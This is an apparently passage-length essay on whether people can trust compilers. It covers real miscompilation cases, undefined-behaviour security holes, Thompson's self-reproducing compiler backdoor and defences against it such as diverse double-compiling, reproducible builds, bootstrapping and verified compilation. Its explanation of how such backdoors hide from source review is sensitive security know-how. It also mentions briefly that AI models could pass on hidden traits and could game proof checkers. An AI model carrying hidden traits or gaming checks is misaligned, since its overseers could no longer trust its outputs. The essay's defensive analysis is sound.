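Cloudflare, which handles 84 million web requests a second for its customers, noticed occasional crashes in one of its services on machines with arm64 processors. Cloudflare's *How we found a bug in Go's arm64 compiler* (2025) recounts that engineers first suspected some old error-handling code and removed it. The crashes stopped, but a month later they were back, at up to 30 a day. The engineers eventually noticed that every crash of one type had happened while the Go language's runtime was pausing the same library function, but they audited the code and found nothing.

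The engineers made their breakthrough when they opened a core dump, a copy of a program's memory at the moment it crashed, in a debugger. They displayed the function's machine code and saw that the runtime had paused the function between two addition instructions. When a function finishes, it has to move the stack pointer, which marks the program's current place in its working memory. A single arm64 addition has room for only a small constant, so Go's compiler had split a large move into two additions. A pause between them left the pointer only partly adjusted, and the garbage collector then followed it to a meaningless address and crashed the program.

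Both additions were correct, and so was their total. Someone who could read arm64 assembly but didn't know how Go pauses functions would have seen no fault. To find the fault, the engineers needed to read machine code and understand the runtime. The investigation took weeks, and they had to learn about parts of Go that programmers rarely need to consider. They then wrote a short program that crashed within about a minute and a half, and Go's developers quickly fixed the compiler so that it moves the pointer in one step.

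Users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the complaints to three separate faults in August and September 2025, one of them in the XLA compiler. When Claude writes, it calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and chooses among the most likely. In December 2024, engineers had noticed that the most likely token sometimes disappeared from the list on TPUs, and they had added a workaround. They later found that this happened because the model calculated probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but XLA's default settings allowed it to use 32-bit numbers for some steps, so steps that should have ranked the same token highest did not.

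XLA was behaving as its designers intended, so the engineers rewrote their own code and removed the workaround. They did not know that the workaround had also been hiding a real compiler bug. XLA's fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens occasionally gave entirely wrong answers with some model set-ups, when the chips processed certain numbers of requests together. The symptoms changed depending on which operations ran before or after the method, and even on whether the engineers had switched on their debugging tools.

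Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. The engineers isolated it more by comparing results than by reading compiler output. They reduced the fault to a small program that gave correct results on an ordinary processor, and sent it to the XLA engineers who had developed the approximate method. This work required a good understanding of number formats and of how the calculation was spread over many chips. Anthropic switched to an exact method while the XLA team worked on a fix. It also suspected the bug had affected another model, Sonnet 4, but could never reproduce it there.

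In a third case, described by Cano and colleagues, a Google customer's evaluation results became 100 times worse after a compiler update. To save a few bytes of memory, XLA had left out a record of which parts of a result it had already visited, so when it returned to one of those parts, it overwrote the running total instead of adding to it. Google's daily tests had flagged the error a few days earlier, but nobody had finished a fix. Compiler engineers tend to doubt bugs that appear only in unusual configurations, and here someone needed to judge how serious the warning was. The team took the next such warning more seriously, and a fix was already on the way when another customer's search system began losing about 30% of its top results.

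### Wrong to the programmer, legal under the standard

Programmers often blame the compiler for something the language allows. If a program has undefined behaviour on some input x, the set of permitted results P(x) contains everything, so no translation of it can be wrong on that input. Compilers use this freedom to produce faster code. *CSMITHEDGE* (Even-Mendoza, Cadar and Donaldson) gives the example of a function that multiplies a number by itself and prints a warning if the answer is negative. A programmer might write this to detect overflow, since a true square is never negative. With the input 1,000,000, the unoptimised program prints the warning. The optimised one prints nothing, because signed overflow is undefined and the compiler may assume it never happens, which makes the test redundant.

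Security checks are especially vulnerable to this. Yang and colleagues cite an example from Native Client, Google's system for running untrusted code safely inside a browser. During a routine cleanup, programmers changed an expression so that it shifted a 32-bit number by 32 places, which C leaves undefined. The compiler then reduced a safety check to an instruction that did nothing.

The best-known case is from the Linux kernel in 2009. A driver for virtual network devices used a pointer to fetch data before checking whether the pointer was null, meaning that it pointed to nothing. Using a null pointer is undefined in C, so GCC could assume that the pointer was not null, and it deleted the check. This turned what should have been a crash into a way to take over the machine, and the security researcher Brad Spengler published a working demonstration that July. The kernel's developers put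 the check first and also began compiling the kernel with an option that tells GCC to keep such checks. A source reviewer could have found the fault without reading assembly, but only by knowing the rule about null pointers and how optimisers use it.

Reviewing source code is much less useful against timing leaks. Cryptographic programmers try to write code whose running time doesn't reveal secrets, but the C standard doesn't specify how long operations take, so a compiler can undo this work. In 2024 Antoon Purnal of the security company PQShield showed that some versions of Clang did so with the reference code for Kyber, an encryption method designed to resist quantum computers. The programmers had written one step without branches, but with certain settings Clang turned it into a branch that depended on secret data. Purnal used the resulting difference in timing to recover a key within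 minutes. The source looked safe and the program's output was correct, so to find the problem someone had to look for a branch in the machine code or measure the program's timing, and had to know why a branch there was dangerous.

Ordinary differential testing is nearly useless for finding such cases, because Csmith deliberately avoids undefined behaviour and a timing leak doesn't change a program's output. Finding them takes tests designed to check a particular security property. Oh and Kim (2026), in *Detecting Compiler-Introduced Security Bugs via IR Mutation and Coverage-Guided Fuzzing*, altered programs just before LLVM optimised them and then ran the results on many inputs. They found 23 previously unknown security bugs that optimisation had introduced in a single version of LLVM.

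### The bugs that nobody has found

This history seems reassuring. Hardly any programmers could read compiler output, yet a few specialists found hundreds of bugs, compiler teams fixed most of them, and the bugs barely affected ordinary software. Secret Club (2024) describes a miscompilation that an experienced developer accidentally added to Clang's development version, where it lasted only about a week.

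However, the record includes only the bugs that somebody found. Nobody knows how many remain, but several signs suggest that the number is not small. When one method of testing stops finding bugs, another often finds more. Almost all of Orion's reports came from Csmith-generated programs that had not triggered any bug until Orion altered them. By July 2019, Regehr could run a million Csmith tests on LLVM overnight without a failure. Even-Mendoza and colleagues call such compilers "immune" to a particular tester. They relaxed some of Csmith's restrictions, discarded the programs that turned out to be invalid, and found seven new miscompilations in GCC, LLVM and Microsoft's compiler that intensive testing with the original Csmith had missed.

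The same caution applies to newer compilers. Regehr, in *claude c compiler*, tested a C compiler written by AI. After 11 bug fixes, it miscompiled none of about 200,000 programs from Csmith and a similar number from another generator, YARPGen. This result is impressive, but it shows only that these two generators no longer find the compiler's faults easily.

Another sign is that users and testers seldom found the same bug. Csmith's creators found 95 wrong-code bugs in GCC and LLVM. By their conservative count, application programmers independently reported one of these bugs only eight times. Perhaps most of the bugs had never affected anyone, or developers fixed them before they could. But some users may have hit one, seen a strange result and never traced it to the compiler. The field cases make this hard to dismiss. Cloudflare's bug caused a crash, which people notice, and the company was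 large enough to see a rare crash many times a day. A smaller company might have seen it once a year and restarted the machine. If the bug had slightly altered a number instead, it is not clear whether anyone would have investigated.

The best reply is that people notice common and serious bugs, so the remaining ones should be rare or mild. Marcozzi and colleagues' results support this for LLVM, which millions of people use and researchers have tested for years. The argument is weaker for XLA, because the compiler, the chips and the programs all change quickly and several silent errors have reached customers. It is also weaker for security, because an attacker can search for the one input that triggers a rare fault. It applies only to accidental bugs, since someone who planted a fault in a compiler would make sure that ordinary use and random tests did not reveal it.

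## Could a compiler hide a backdoor from everyone who reads its source?

It could, and security researchers have known how since the early 1970s. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system. In a trusting-trust attack, the backdoor exists only in the compiler's binary, the machine code that people run. When someone uses that binary to rebuild the compiler from clean source, it copies the backdoor into the new binary, so people can read every line of the source and find nothing wrong.

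### A warning about Multics

In the early 1970s, two US Air Force officers, Paul Karger and Roger Schell, broke into Multics, an operating system whose designers had made security a priority. *Multics Security Evaluation Vulnerability Analysis* (Karger and Schell, 1974) also considered how intruders could keep their access after the maintainers fixed the flaws that had let them in. An intruder could hide a backdoor by changing a program's machine code but not its source. To find it, somebody would have to compare the machine code with the compiler's listing bit by bit. But the backdoor would disappear when anyone recompiled the program.

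Recompiling everything therefore looked like a good defence, and the Pentagon's contract required the manufacturer, Honeywell, to deliver source code for this purpose. But Karger and Schell saw that an intruder could get around it by changing the compiler. Most of the core of Multics was written in the language PL/I, and so was the PL/I compiler. The altered compiler could add a backdoor whenever it compiled part of the core, and could copy the alteration into the new compiler whenever it compiled its own source. Karger and Schell estimated that this would cost perhaps five times as much as the break-ins they had carried out, and thought that even several hundred times as much would be trivial to a foreign agent.

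### Thompson's three steps

Karger and Schell described the attack but did not build it. Ken Thompson, who created Unix with Dennis Ritchie, read about the idea and had a working version by 1975. He explained it in his 1983 Turing Award lecture. The printed version, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), has three steps.

Thompson began with an old programmers' pastime, writing a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. He pointed out that such a program can carry any amount of extra material and will copy that too.

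Thompson then showed that a compiler can contain facts that are missing from its source. C programmers write a backslash followed by the letter n when they want a new line in text. The compiler replaces these two characters with the machine's number for a new line, usually 10. But the C compiler is itself written in C, so its source can define backslash-n as backslash-n, without the number 10 appearing anywhere. This circular definition works because the programmer compiles it with an existing binary that already contains the number. Somebody first had to write 10 in the source, compile it, and install the result. They could then switch to the circular definition, and each new binary got the number from the one that compiled it. Thompson called this as close to a "learning" program as he had seen, and some researchers now suggest that AI models could pass on hidden traits in a similar way.

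In the last step, Thompson replaced the harmless number with a backdoor. He made two changes to the compiler's source. The first made the compiler detect when it was compiling the login program and insert code that accepted a secret password as well as the real one. The second made it detect when it was compiling itself and use the self-copying trick to put both changes back. Thompson compiled this source, installed the binary, and deleted the changes. The source of both programs was then clean, but anyone who rebuilt them with that binary got the backdoor again.

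Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people from code they can't trust. He added that he could have attacked an assembler or even the processor's microcode, where a fault would be even harder to find.

Someone who read the compiler's machine code could in principle have found the backdoor, but only with a tool that displayed the code accurately. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010), which dates from 2005, reports that Thompson also altered the disassembler, the program that turns machine code into readable assembly, to hide the attack. The code that Thompson eventually released doesn't do this, so Wheeler may be describing another version.

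### The group that noticed

At a conference in March 2023, Thompson said he had been waiting since the lecture for somebody to ask for the code. Russ Cox, one of the developers of the Go language, asked that September. Cox's blog post *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (research!rsc, 2023) describes running the code in a simulator of an early version of Unix. The code had 99 lines, plus a 20-line script, and Cox could hardly believe how short it was.

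Thompson had also tried the attack on colleagues. In 1975 the Programmer's Workbench group, elsewhere in Bell Labs, copied his altered compiler. The group later noticed that something was wrong and removed the backdoor, and by every account it spread no further. Accounts differ on what revealed it and how much the group understood.

Several people who were at Bell Labs discussed this in 2021 in *Thompson trojan put into practice*, a thread on a Unix history mailing list. McIlroy (2021) recalled that a vigilant person at PWB had spotted an experimental compiler on the research machine and taken a copy. He was impressed that the group found the backdoor without looking for one. Thompson (2021) replied that a bug in his code had made the compiler grow by one byte each time PWB recompiled it. He said PWB's programmers played with it until they broke the self-copying part, but he was not sure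 they ever realised what was going on. Linderman (2021) remembered that Larry Wehr, perhaps because of the extra byte, had listed the names inside the binary and found a subroutine that was not in the source.

Plotnick's *Need trojan horse info* (1983) reproduces two older accounts, from messages sent in November 1982. John Mashey, who used one of the affected PWB systems, also remembered the unexplained name. Thompson had put the extra code in a separate function, and Mashey thought the group would never have found the backdoor if Thompson "hadn't been lazy" in this way. Mashey also doubted that anyone would have understood it if Thompson had not left everything lying around on the research machine. Ritchie recalled only that the backdoor lasted several months, until someone copied the affected part of the compiler from another system.

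These accounts are mostly compatible. Someone noticed an oddity in the binary, and the group found a clue by comparing the binary's names with the source. This took a standard tool and good knowledge of the source, but probably not much reading of machine code.

Both clues were Thompson's mistakes, though. A more careful attacker could have avoided the telltale name, and could have caught the growth by rebuilding the compiler and checking that the new binary was identical. The version that Cox ran doesn't have the growth bug. So the episode is good evidence that alert programmers can catch a careless attack, but very little evidence about whether they would catch a careful one. We also shouldn't expect to have heard of any attacks that succeeded completely.

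Karger and Schell (2002) recall in *Thirty Years Later* that they planted a harmless backdoor in the copy of Multics that Honeywell's developers used at MIT. They changed the machine code directly, without involving the compiler, and Honeywell unknowingly shipped the backdoor to the Pentagon. Their 1974 report hinted at it, but nobody found it until about a year after publication, when it gave an odd error during a security audit at General Motors. Even the auditors, who were looking for security problems, noticed it only because it malfunctioned.

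*David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* includes another story, from the programmer Mike Stute. He recalled spending 15 days trying to modify a program before realising that the compiler was inserting hidden messages into it. Rebuilding the compiler from source did not help, because a former graduate student had made it reinfect itself. The compiler also added a backdoor to the login program. This is one person's recollection, but if it is accurate, the messages exposed the more serious attack on the login program.

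### How people discovered real attacks

Most attackers who target programmers' tools have used simpler methods than Thompson's backdoor. In 2015 attackers persuaded developers to use a counterfeit copy of Xcode, Apple's software for writing iPhone apps. The counterfeit added malicious code to whatever the developers built with it. The security company FireEye estimated that it had affected more than 4,000 apps, and several security firms found the code in apps already in Apple's store.

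In 2019 the security company Kaspersky disclosed that attackers had changed a single line in the development tools of at least three games companies. The tools then used a malicious library in place of one from Microsoft, while the games' own source code stayed clean. The attackers who compromised the software company SolarWinds also inserted their backdoor as the company built its product. FireEye discovered that attack in December 2020, after its staff noticed someone had registered an unfamiliar phone to an employee's account.

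The xz case of 2024 is closer to what happened at PWB. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, noticed that remote logins on a test machine were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to xz, a compression library that many Linux systems load into their remote-login program. A contributor who had spent more than two years earning the maintainer's trust had hidden a backdoor in files that looked like test data. The script that activated it was in the release packages but not in the project's public source repository.

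The backdoor had already reached development versions of Debian and Fedora, two widely used Linux distributions, but not their stable releases. Freund said he was not a security researcher or a reverse engineer, but he knew how to measure a program's performance and inspect its compiled code, and he thought a half-second delay was worth investigating.

The xz backdoor did not copy itself through a compiler. Anyone could have found the extra script by comparing a release package with the repository, but apparently nobody did so in time. In all of these cases, people noticed strange behaviour in finished software or on a network and then looked for the cause. None of the alarms came from routine checks that a binary matched its source.

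### Using one compiler to check another

In diverse double-compiling, testers rebuild a compiler with a second, independent compiler and check that the final binaries match bit for bit, so they don't depend on this kind of luck. Henry Spencer posted the idea in a few sentences in 1998. When someone asked about such checks on a GCC developers' mailing list in 2004, one person replied, "I guess we all sorta hope someone else is doing it". Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, formally proved the method and tried it on real compilers.

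Cox's blog post has a convenient way to label the steps. Compiler 1 is the binary under suspicion, and S is the source code that supposedly produced it. Compiler 2 is an independent compiler for the same language. The testers compile S three times:

| Compiler they run | Source they compile | Compiler they get |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | S | 2.1 |
| 1 | S | 1.1 |
| 2.1 | S | 2.1.1 |

The next step is to test whether 1.1 and 2.1.1 are identical, that is, whether c(S, 1) = c(S, c(S, 2)), where c(S, X) is the binary that compiler X produces from source S.

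If S really is the source of compiler 1, then compilers 1 and 2.1 should behave in the same way, even though they will contain different instructions because different compilers made them. Wheeler compares this to compiling a program that prints the sum of 2 and 2. Two compilers will turn it into different instructions, but both versions should print 4. A compiler's output is machine code, so when compilers 1 and 2.1 both compile S, they should produce identical files.

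Suppose compiler 1 contains Thompson's backdoor. It recognises S as its own source and puts the backdoor into 1.1. Compiler 2 has no such instructions, so 2.1 and 2.1.1 are both clean. The two files therefore differ, and the testers know something is wrong.

If the files match, compiler 1 did not add anything hidden when it compiled itself. It could still contain a backdoor that it doesn't pass on, for example one that affects only the login program. Testers can rule this out by checking that compiler 1 is identical to 1.1, or they can discard compiler 1 and use 1.1. In Wheeler's version, they compare 2.1.1 directly with compiler 1. If the supplier made compiler 1 with an older compiler, the testers also need the older compiler's source, which they first compile with compiler 2.

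Wheeler tested diverse double-compiling on a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler. The clean and corrupted versions both compiled an ordinary program correctly and could rebuild themselves, but the test exposed the corrupted one. The differences between the files showed that it was checking for a login program, which a normal compiler doesn't need to do.

### What a match depends on

A match shows that a binary corresponds to its source, but somebody still has to read the source to check that it is harmless. The method is useful because it lets people check the compiler by reading source code, which they do every day, instead of an enormous file of machine code.

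Wheeler used automated proof software to show that this conclusion follows from a list of assumptions. Compiler 2 must compile the source as its authors intended, including any unofficial extensions to the language. The compiler under test must always produce the same output from the same input. The testers also need trustworthy copies of the files and a trustworthy tool for comparing them.

Independence is the hardest assumption to establish. If both compilers contain the same backdoor, 1.1 and 2.1.1 will match. The testers only need to know that compiler 2 has no backdoor that would affect this test in the same way, even if it has others. Wheeler accepts that they usually can't prove this, and describes a successful test as more like a legal proof than a mathematical one.

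There are several ways to strengthen the case. Testers can choose a compiler from a different organisation, preferably one that nobody has ever compiled with compiler 1. They can run it on a different type of processor, or choose a version that is older than compiler 1, since an attacker could hardly have prepared it for a program that did not exist. They can repeat the test with several compilers. They can even write one themselves. It may be slow and limited, as long as it can compile this one program, and a small compiler is easier to inspect. (Users of proof assistants value small, independent proof kernels for similar reasons.)

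All this favours the defender, because the attacker has to corrupt in advance every compiler the testers might use.

For a realistic trial, Wheeler checked a version of GCC with Intel's proprietary compiler. He argued that Intel would not have risked including much of GCC's code, because that would have violated GCC's licence. An attacker would therefore have had to break into two organisations and write different malicious code for each. The argument is sensible, but it relies on judgements about companies and copyright law as well as on knowledge of compilers.

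The files did not match at first. Wheeler spent a long time tracing the difference back through the machine code of a very large program. According to GCC's documentation, the build process recompiled everything in the second round, but it actually copied one library from the first, so the finished compiler mixed two compilers' output. When Wheeler forced it to recompile the library, the files matched bit for bit. An earlier trial on a small compiler called TinyCC had exposed an ordinary bug in its handling of 8-bit numbers.

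Explaining a mismatch like this may take an expert weeks. If nobody can explain it, people may be tempted to dismiss it as harmless.

The GCC trial was also limited because Wheeler tested a compiler he had built specially for it. His colleague Aaron Hatcher had tried to check the GCC binaries that came with Fedora, but Fedora had not recorded enough about how it built them. Anyone could read the published source, but Hatcher could not confirm that it matched the compiler Fedora's users ran.

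### Getting the same file twice

Hatcher needed a reproducible build, one that produces identical binaries from identical source. Many builds don't, because they put the time, a folder name or the user's name into the binary. When Cox ran Thompson's code, the name of the source file alone was enough to make two compilers differ. If 1.1 and 2.1.1 differ for reasons like this, a mismatch is only weak evidence of a backdoor, since compilers without one would fail the test too.

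Reproducible builds are also useful without a second compiler. Anyone can rebuild a program and compare the result with the file the supplier distributes. This would probably have exposed an attack like the one on SolarWinds, where the supplier's build system added code that was not in the source. It would not have exposed the xz backdoor, because anyone who rebuilt the library from the release package would have got the same backdoor. The comparison also fails if everyone uses the same corrupted compiler, because their rebuilt copies will all match. People therefore need reproducible builds, diverse double-compiling and careful source review, since each can catch attacks the others miss.

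Go's developers have made their compiler reproducible and published programs that help other people check it. They used these programs to verify one version of the Go tools that came with Ubuntu, without using Ubuntu. They also build each version of the compiler with an earlier release, in a chain that goes back to Go 1.4, the last version whose compiler was written in C. Cox argues that a self-copying backdoor could not stay hidden in this chain. However, anyone who starts from Go 1.4 needs a C compiler and must still decide whether to trust it.

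Debian has the larger goal of letting people reproduce every package it distributes, byte for byte. Wheeler's page, which includes material from 2026, reports a lot of progress. By 2025, well over 90% of packages for ordinary PCs came out identical in the project's own tests. Those tests build a package twice and compare the results, so they show that the build is repeatable, but not that Debian's published binary came from the published source. To check the published binaries, volunteers have more recently begun to rebuild the packages that users download and publish the results, and some packages still fail.

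Most users will never do this themselves, and they don't need to if a few independent groups do it and report mismatches. It is less clear that enough groups will. On research!rsc, Cox estimated in 2023 that "approximately no one" checks whether the binaries in systems like Linux match their source. Wheeler's page cites interviews, published by Simon Butler and colleagues in 2022, in which businesses saw reproducible builds as a sign of quality but could not identify any tangible commercial value.

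### A path that people had forgotten

People need a compiler to rebuild a compiler, a problem Mashey mentioned in 1982. When the PWB group wanted Ritchie's newest compiler, their old one could seldom compile the new source, so they had to take a new binary as well. This made it much easier for Thompson's backdoor to get in.

Programmers later became more dependent on existing binaries. In 2013 GCC's developers started requiring a C++ compiler to build GCC, which itself compiles C++. In 2018 the developers of the GNU C library, which most Linux programs use, started requiring Python, even though building Python normally requires a C compiler and a C library. This caused no trouble in daily work because everyone already had the binaries, but someone with only source code could no longer build either project.

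People still knew how to write compilers, and some could still read machine code, but nobody had kept a working path from readable source to a modern system. Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* (2023) reports that GNU's developers had implemented much of the necessary practice in the early 1990s, but that people had forgotten much of it by the time Guix's developers tried to recreate it.

Guix is a free system for building and installing software. It started from about 250 MB of existing binaries, which its developers described as "practically non-auditable". They cut this by half in 2019 and to a quarter of the original size in 2020. In January 2021 Jan Nieuwenhuizen announced the first working version of a design that started from a program of only 357 bytes and used it to build everything needed for "hello", a program that prints a greeting (Nieuwenhuizen 2021, *wip-full-source-bootstrap*).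 Guix adopted the design in April 2023 for a collection of more than 22,000 packages.

The 357-byte seed is a program called hex0. It reads pairs of hexadecimal digits, like those in the machine-code column for `adder2`, and turns each pair into a byte. Its source lists the program's own bytes in this form, with comments explaining the instructions. Because the digits correspond exactly to the binary, Guix counts the binary as source. An assembly programmer could plausibly check all 357 bytes by hand, which nobody could do with 250 MB.

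Hex0 builds a slightly more capable tool, which builds another, and after several more steps this produces a small C compiler. That compiler builds Mes, a program of about 5,000 lines of simple C that runs programs written in Scheme. Mes then runs a second C compiler, written in Scheme, which can build a modified TinyCC. This leads to a very old version of GCC, then to newer ones, and eventually to the rest of the system. The old versions of GCC are useful because, unlike recent ones, they can be built without C++.

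A small group took years to recover this lapsed ability, with the help of old source code that other people had kept. Guix reported that the community had grown from two people to around 100 in six years, but it was counting people in a chat channel, and probably far fewer wrote the code. The NLnet Foundation, a Dutch charity, paid for some of the work.

The path also needs upkeep. The old version of GCC that Guix relied on doesn't support RISC-V, a newer family of processors, and by the time GCC's developers added that support, building GCC required C++. Ekaitz Zarraga therefore had to add RISC-V support to an older version. If nobody does this for the next new processor, the path won't work on those machines.

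The bootstrap was also incomplete. In 2023 Guix still used a 25 MiB binary to run the first steps, about a tenth of the original 250 MB, and LWN titled its report *The Guix (almost) full-source bootstrap* (LWN, 2023). More than 1,700 packages depended on the Haskell compiler, which apparently still came from an earlier binary of itself. Even with a 357-byte seed, people still have to read the far longer source code of the steps built on it, from Mes to GCC.

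People have used diverse double-compiling to check part of this path. They built the Mes C compiler on Guix, Debian and Nix, with three different major versions of GCC, and got identical files every time. They later got the same result with TinyCC. Wheeler welcomed this as the first public use of the method on a real binary by anyone but himself, but cautioned that the systems were fairly similar. Three of the tests used GCC, and the systems shared many components, including the Linux kernel.

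All of these checks also ran on processors that the testers had to trust. Wheeler thinks the method could extend to hardware, but chips are much harder to compare than files, and chip designers often can't legally obtain the full details of the components they buy.

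## What do proofs and certification spare people from reading, and what do they leave?

Diverse double-compiling can show that a compiler's binary matches its source, but a compiler that passes this check can still miscompile programs. A mathematical proof can rule this out for every program the compiler accepts. A machine can check the proof, so people have much less to read, but they still have to judge what the proof covers and what it assumes.

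### A small program that checks proofs

People write formal statements and proofs in a proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), and the software checks them. Lean's chief architect gives a small example in a talk, *Lean* (de Moura, 2026). He defines a number n as odd if there is some k for which n = 2k + 1. Lean accepts a proof that 3 is odd if the user supplies k = 1, and rejects it if the user supplies k = 2.

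Most proofs are far too long to write out in full, so people use programs called tactics to fill in the steps. Tactics can be complicated and contain bugs, but they have to produce a complete proof, which a small part of the proof assistant, the proof kernel, then checks. In Rocq, each statement is a type, like the types "number" or "text" in a programming language. A proof is a program of that type, and the kernel checks that the types match. Users have to trust the kernel, but not the tactics or whoever wrote the proof. Lean has several independent kernels, so users can also compare their results.

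Kernels have bugs too. Monniaux and Boulmé cite an average of one critical bug a year in Rocq. They think people are very unlikely to trigger one by accident, notice nothing odd, and end up with a false theorem about a compiler. This seems right for people trying to prove true statements, but less so for an AI system trained to get its proofs accepted.

### CompCert's theorem

The proof of the C compiler CompCert is about what an observer could see a program do. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009), counts as behaviour whether the program stops, runs forever or "goes wrong", for example by reading past the end of an array, together with all its input and output. Let S be the source program and C the compiled one, and write S ⇓ B if S can have behaviour B. If compilation succeeds and S can't go wrong, then for every behaviour B:

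C ⇓ B implies S ⇓ B

In other words, the compiled program does only what its source allows. The theorem doesn't guarantee that compilation will succeed, and Leroy points out that a compiler could satisfy it by rejecting every program. But CompCert should never silently produce wrong code.

The version Leroy describes translates C to assembly in 14 steps, through eight intermediate languages. Each step has its own proof, and the proofs combine into one. The combined proof does not cover the code that reads the C text, or the assembler and linker that turn the assembly into a binary.

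Yang and colleagues spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert with random programs generated by Csmith. In an early version, the compiled code for `-1 <= (1 && x)` returned 0. It should have returned 1 (true), because the right-hand side is always 0 or 1. This bug and five like it were in unverified code at the front of the compiler. Partly in response, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover more of that code.

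Two other bugs came from CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of numbers in instructions. As a result, the compiler produced an instruction containing −44,432, which doesn't fit in the 16 bits available. The proof was valid, but it relied on a description that didn't match the real processor. The assembler rejected the instruction.

The researchers found no wrong-code bugs in the version of CompCert under development in early 2011. They found bugs in the optimisation stages of every other compiler they tested, but none in CompCert's.

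When Monniaux and Boulmé reviewed CompCert's known problems in 2022, they likewise found none in the verified parts. Most were in the last stage, which expands and prints the assembly. In a variant for another processor, for example, this stage printed "and" instead of "nand", which gives the opposite result.

They also found several descriptions that left out the fact that an operation overwrites certain registers. Apparently this never led to wrong code, because CompCert kept nothing important in those registers. But a developer could have added an optimisation that did, proved it correct, and ended up with a compiler that produced wrong code. To notice the danger, someone would have had to compare the formal description with the code that printed the instructions.

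Monniaux and Boulmé suggest that academics have paid too much attention to certain logical assumptions, which had caused no known bugs. They would rather people tested the descriptions of processors and calling conventions against real machines. Their evidence supports this view, but it comes from a single project.

### Reading the output of a verified compiler

The company Framatome uses CompCert for systems that shut down nuclear reactors, as Berard and Kreckel (2026) describe in *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform*. Control engineers draw a diagram of connected blocks, and a program turns the diagram into C. Another tool, which shares no source code with that program, checks that the C has the same blocks and connections as the diagram. CompCert then compiles the C, and Framatome avoids any CompCert feature that lacks a proof.

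In the 1980s, engineers proposed doing this kind of check by hand, reconstructing the specification from the finished program and comparing it with the original specification. This was tedious even for tiny programs. Framatome has automated the check, but its engineers still test the complete system thoroughly and expect to continue.

The proof had made it unnecessary to read CompCert's machine code for errors, but engineers still read it for speed, and this led them to a weak point in the trusted computing base. Berard and Kreckel found that CompCert used slow, unverified code to copy small blocks of data, which is a very common pattern. They replaced most of that code with a proven version, which reduced the amount of unverified code that had to be trusted. Together with a change to the order of the data, the replacement also made the affected functions 1.9 times as fast on average. Framatome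 had not yet adopted the improvements.

### Checking one translation at a time

The LLVM compiler had about 2.6 million lines of code in 2021, far too many to prove correct. Translation validation avoids the problem by checking each compilation instead of the compiler. A separate tool, the validator, compares a program before and after translation and tries to prove that the translation is correct. Leroy notes that no validator can settle every case, and that a validator can be wrong unless somebody has verified it.

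*Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) checks the LLVM compiler's optimisations by turning the comparison between original and optimised code into a logic problem. An automatic solver then looks for an input on which the optimised code does something the original doesn't allow. The solver covers all inputs, not just one at a time as a test does. But Alive2 follows loops for only a limited number of rounds, so it can miss bugs that appear later. The researchers ran it on LLVM's own test suite and reported 47 new bugs, 28 of which developers had fixed by publication.

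Some of these bugs came from disagreements about what LLVM's internal language meant. Its manual was vague about how one instruction, which chooses between two values, should treat the results of certain undefined operations. At least five interpretations were possible, and different parts of LLVM relied on different ones, so the compiler mistranslated real programs. The solver could expose the conflict but couldn't show which interpretation was best. The researchers had to explain the options to LLVM's developers, reach agreement with them, and help correct the manual and the code.

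Alive2 checks only the steps before LLVM produces machine code. Berger, Briles and colleagues (2025), in *Translation Validation for LLVM’s AArch64 Backend*, extended it to the machine code for 64-bit ARM processors, which most phones use, and found 46 more miscompilations. In one, the program changed a single value in a list of 16. If the value's position was out of range, LLVM's rules allowed a useless result, but the compiled code could overwrite unrelated memory. An ordinary test would probably have missed this unless the damage caused a visible problem.

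To build the validator, Berger and colleagues needed a formal description of ARM's instructions. They described about 1,400 instructions by hand, which took a lot of time with a 4,000-page manual. They also made a second description from ARM's own formal specification, which was authoritative but far more detailed than they needed. When the validator reports an error, the fault may be in LLVM or in the validator, and somebody has to work out which. Building the tool clearly required a very good understanding of machine code, but other people can now use it without that knowledge.

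AI is also taking over much of the proof writing. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, had a language model write Lean proofs about 148 LLVM optimisations, half of them deliberately invalid. The model proved all 74 valid ones correct and refuted 73 of the invalid ones. Some of the proofs hold for numbers of any size or for loops that run any number of times, which Alive2 can't handle.

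People needed specialised training to write such proofs by hand. Liao and colleagues let the model write them, but an ordinary program generated each theorem. The system accepted a proof only if it left the theorem and its definitions unchanged, skipped no steps, and used only standard axioms. These precautions are sensible because a kernel will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

### An operating system proved down to its instructions

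seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps programs separate and controls how they communicate. Researchers had proved that its 9,500 lines of C met a specification, using more than 200,000 lines of proof, but they still had to trust the compiler. Sewell, Myreen and Klein tried CompCert, a compiler with its own correctness proof, but were not satisfied (*Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*, 2013). The two proofs used different formal descriptions of C, which might disagree, especially where seL4 deliberately broke the C standard.

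They used ordinary gcc instead, and proved that the 11,736 instructions it produced matched the meaning given to the C code in seL4's proof. It no longer mattered whether gcc followed the C standard, as long as its output matched that meaning. The fully proved version used a lower optimisation setting, which made it 15–20% slower. In *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (2021), seL4's developers announced that they had extended the result to a 64-bit processor design.

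The 2013 proof relied on a formal description of ARM processors that Myreen and another researcher had tested extensively against real chips. The proof left out seL4's assembly routines and the code that controls hardware directly. seL4's *Verified Configurations* still lists gaps in every verified version, including the startup process and the hardware that limits which parts of memory a device can reach. A device with unrestricted access to memory could bypass the separation that the kernel is supposed to provide.

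Users therefore have to know which version they have and whether its assumptions hold on their machine. Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that downloading seL4 is not the same as having a verified kernel. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* reasonably argues that examining a short, explicit list of assumptions is much less work than examining thousands of lines of code. But some of those assumptions need a hardware specialist to check, whereas an ordinary programmer could read much of the code.

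### What aviation rules ask people to trace

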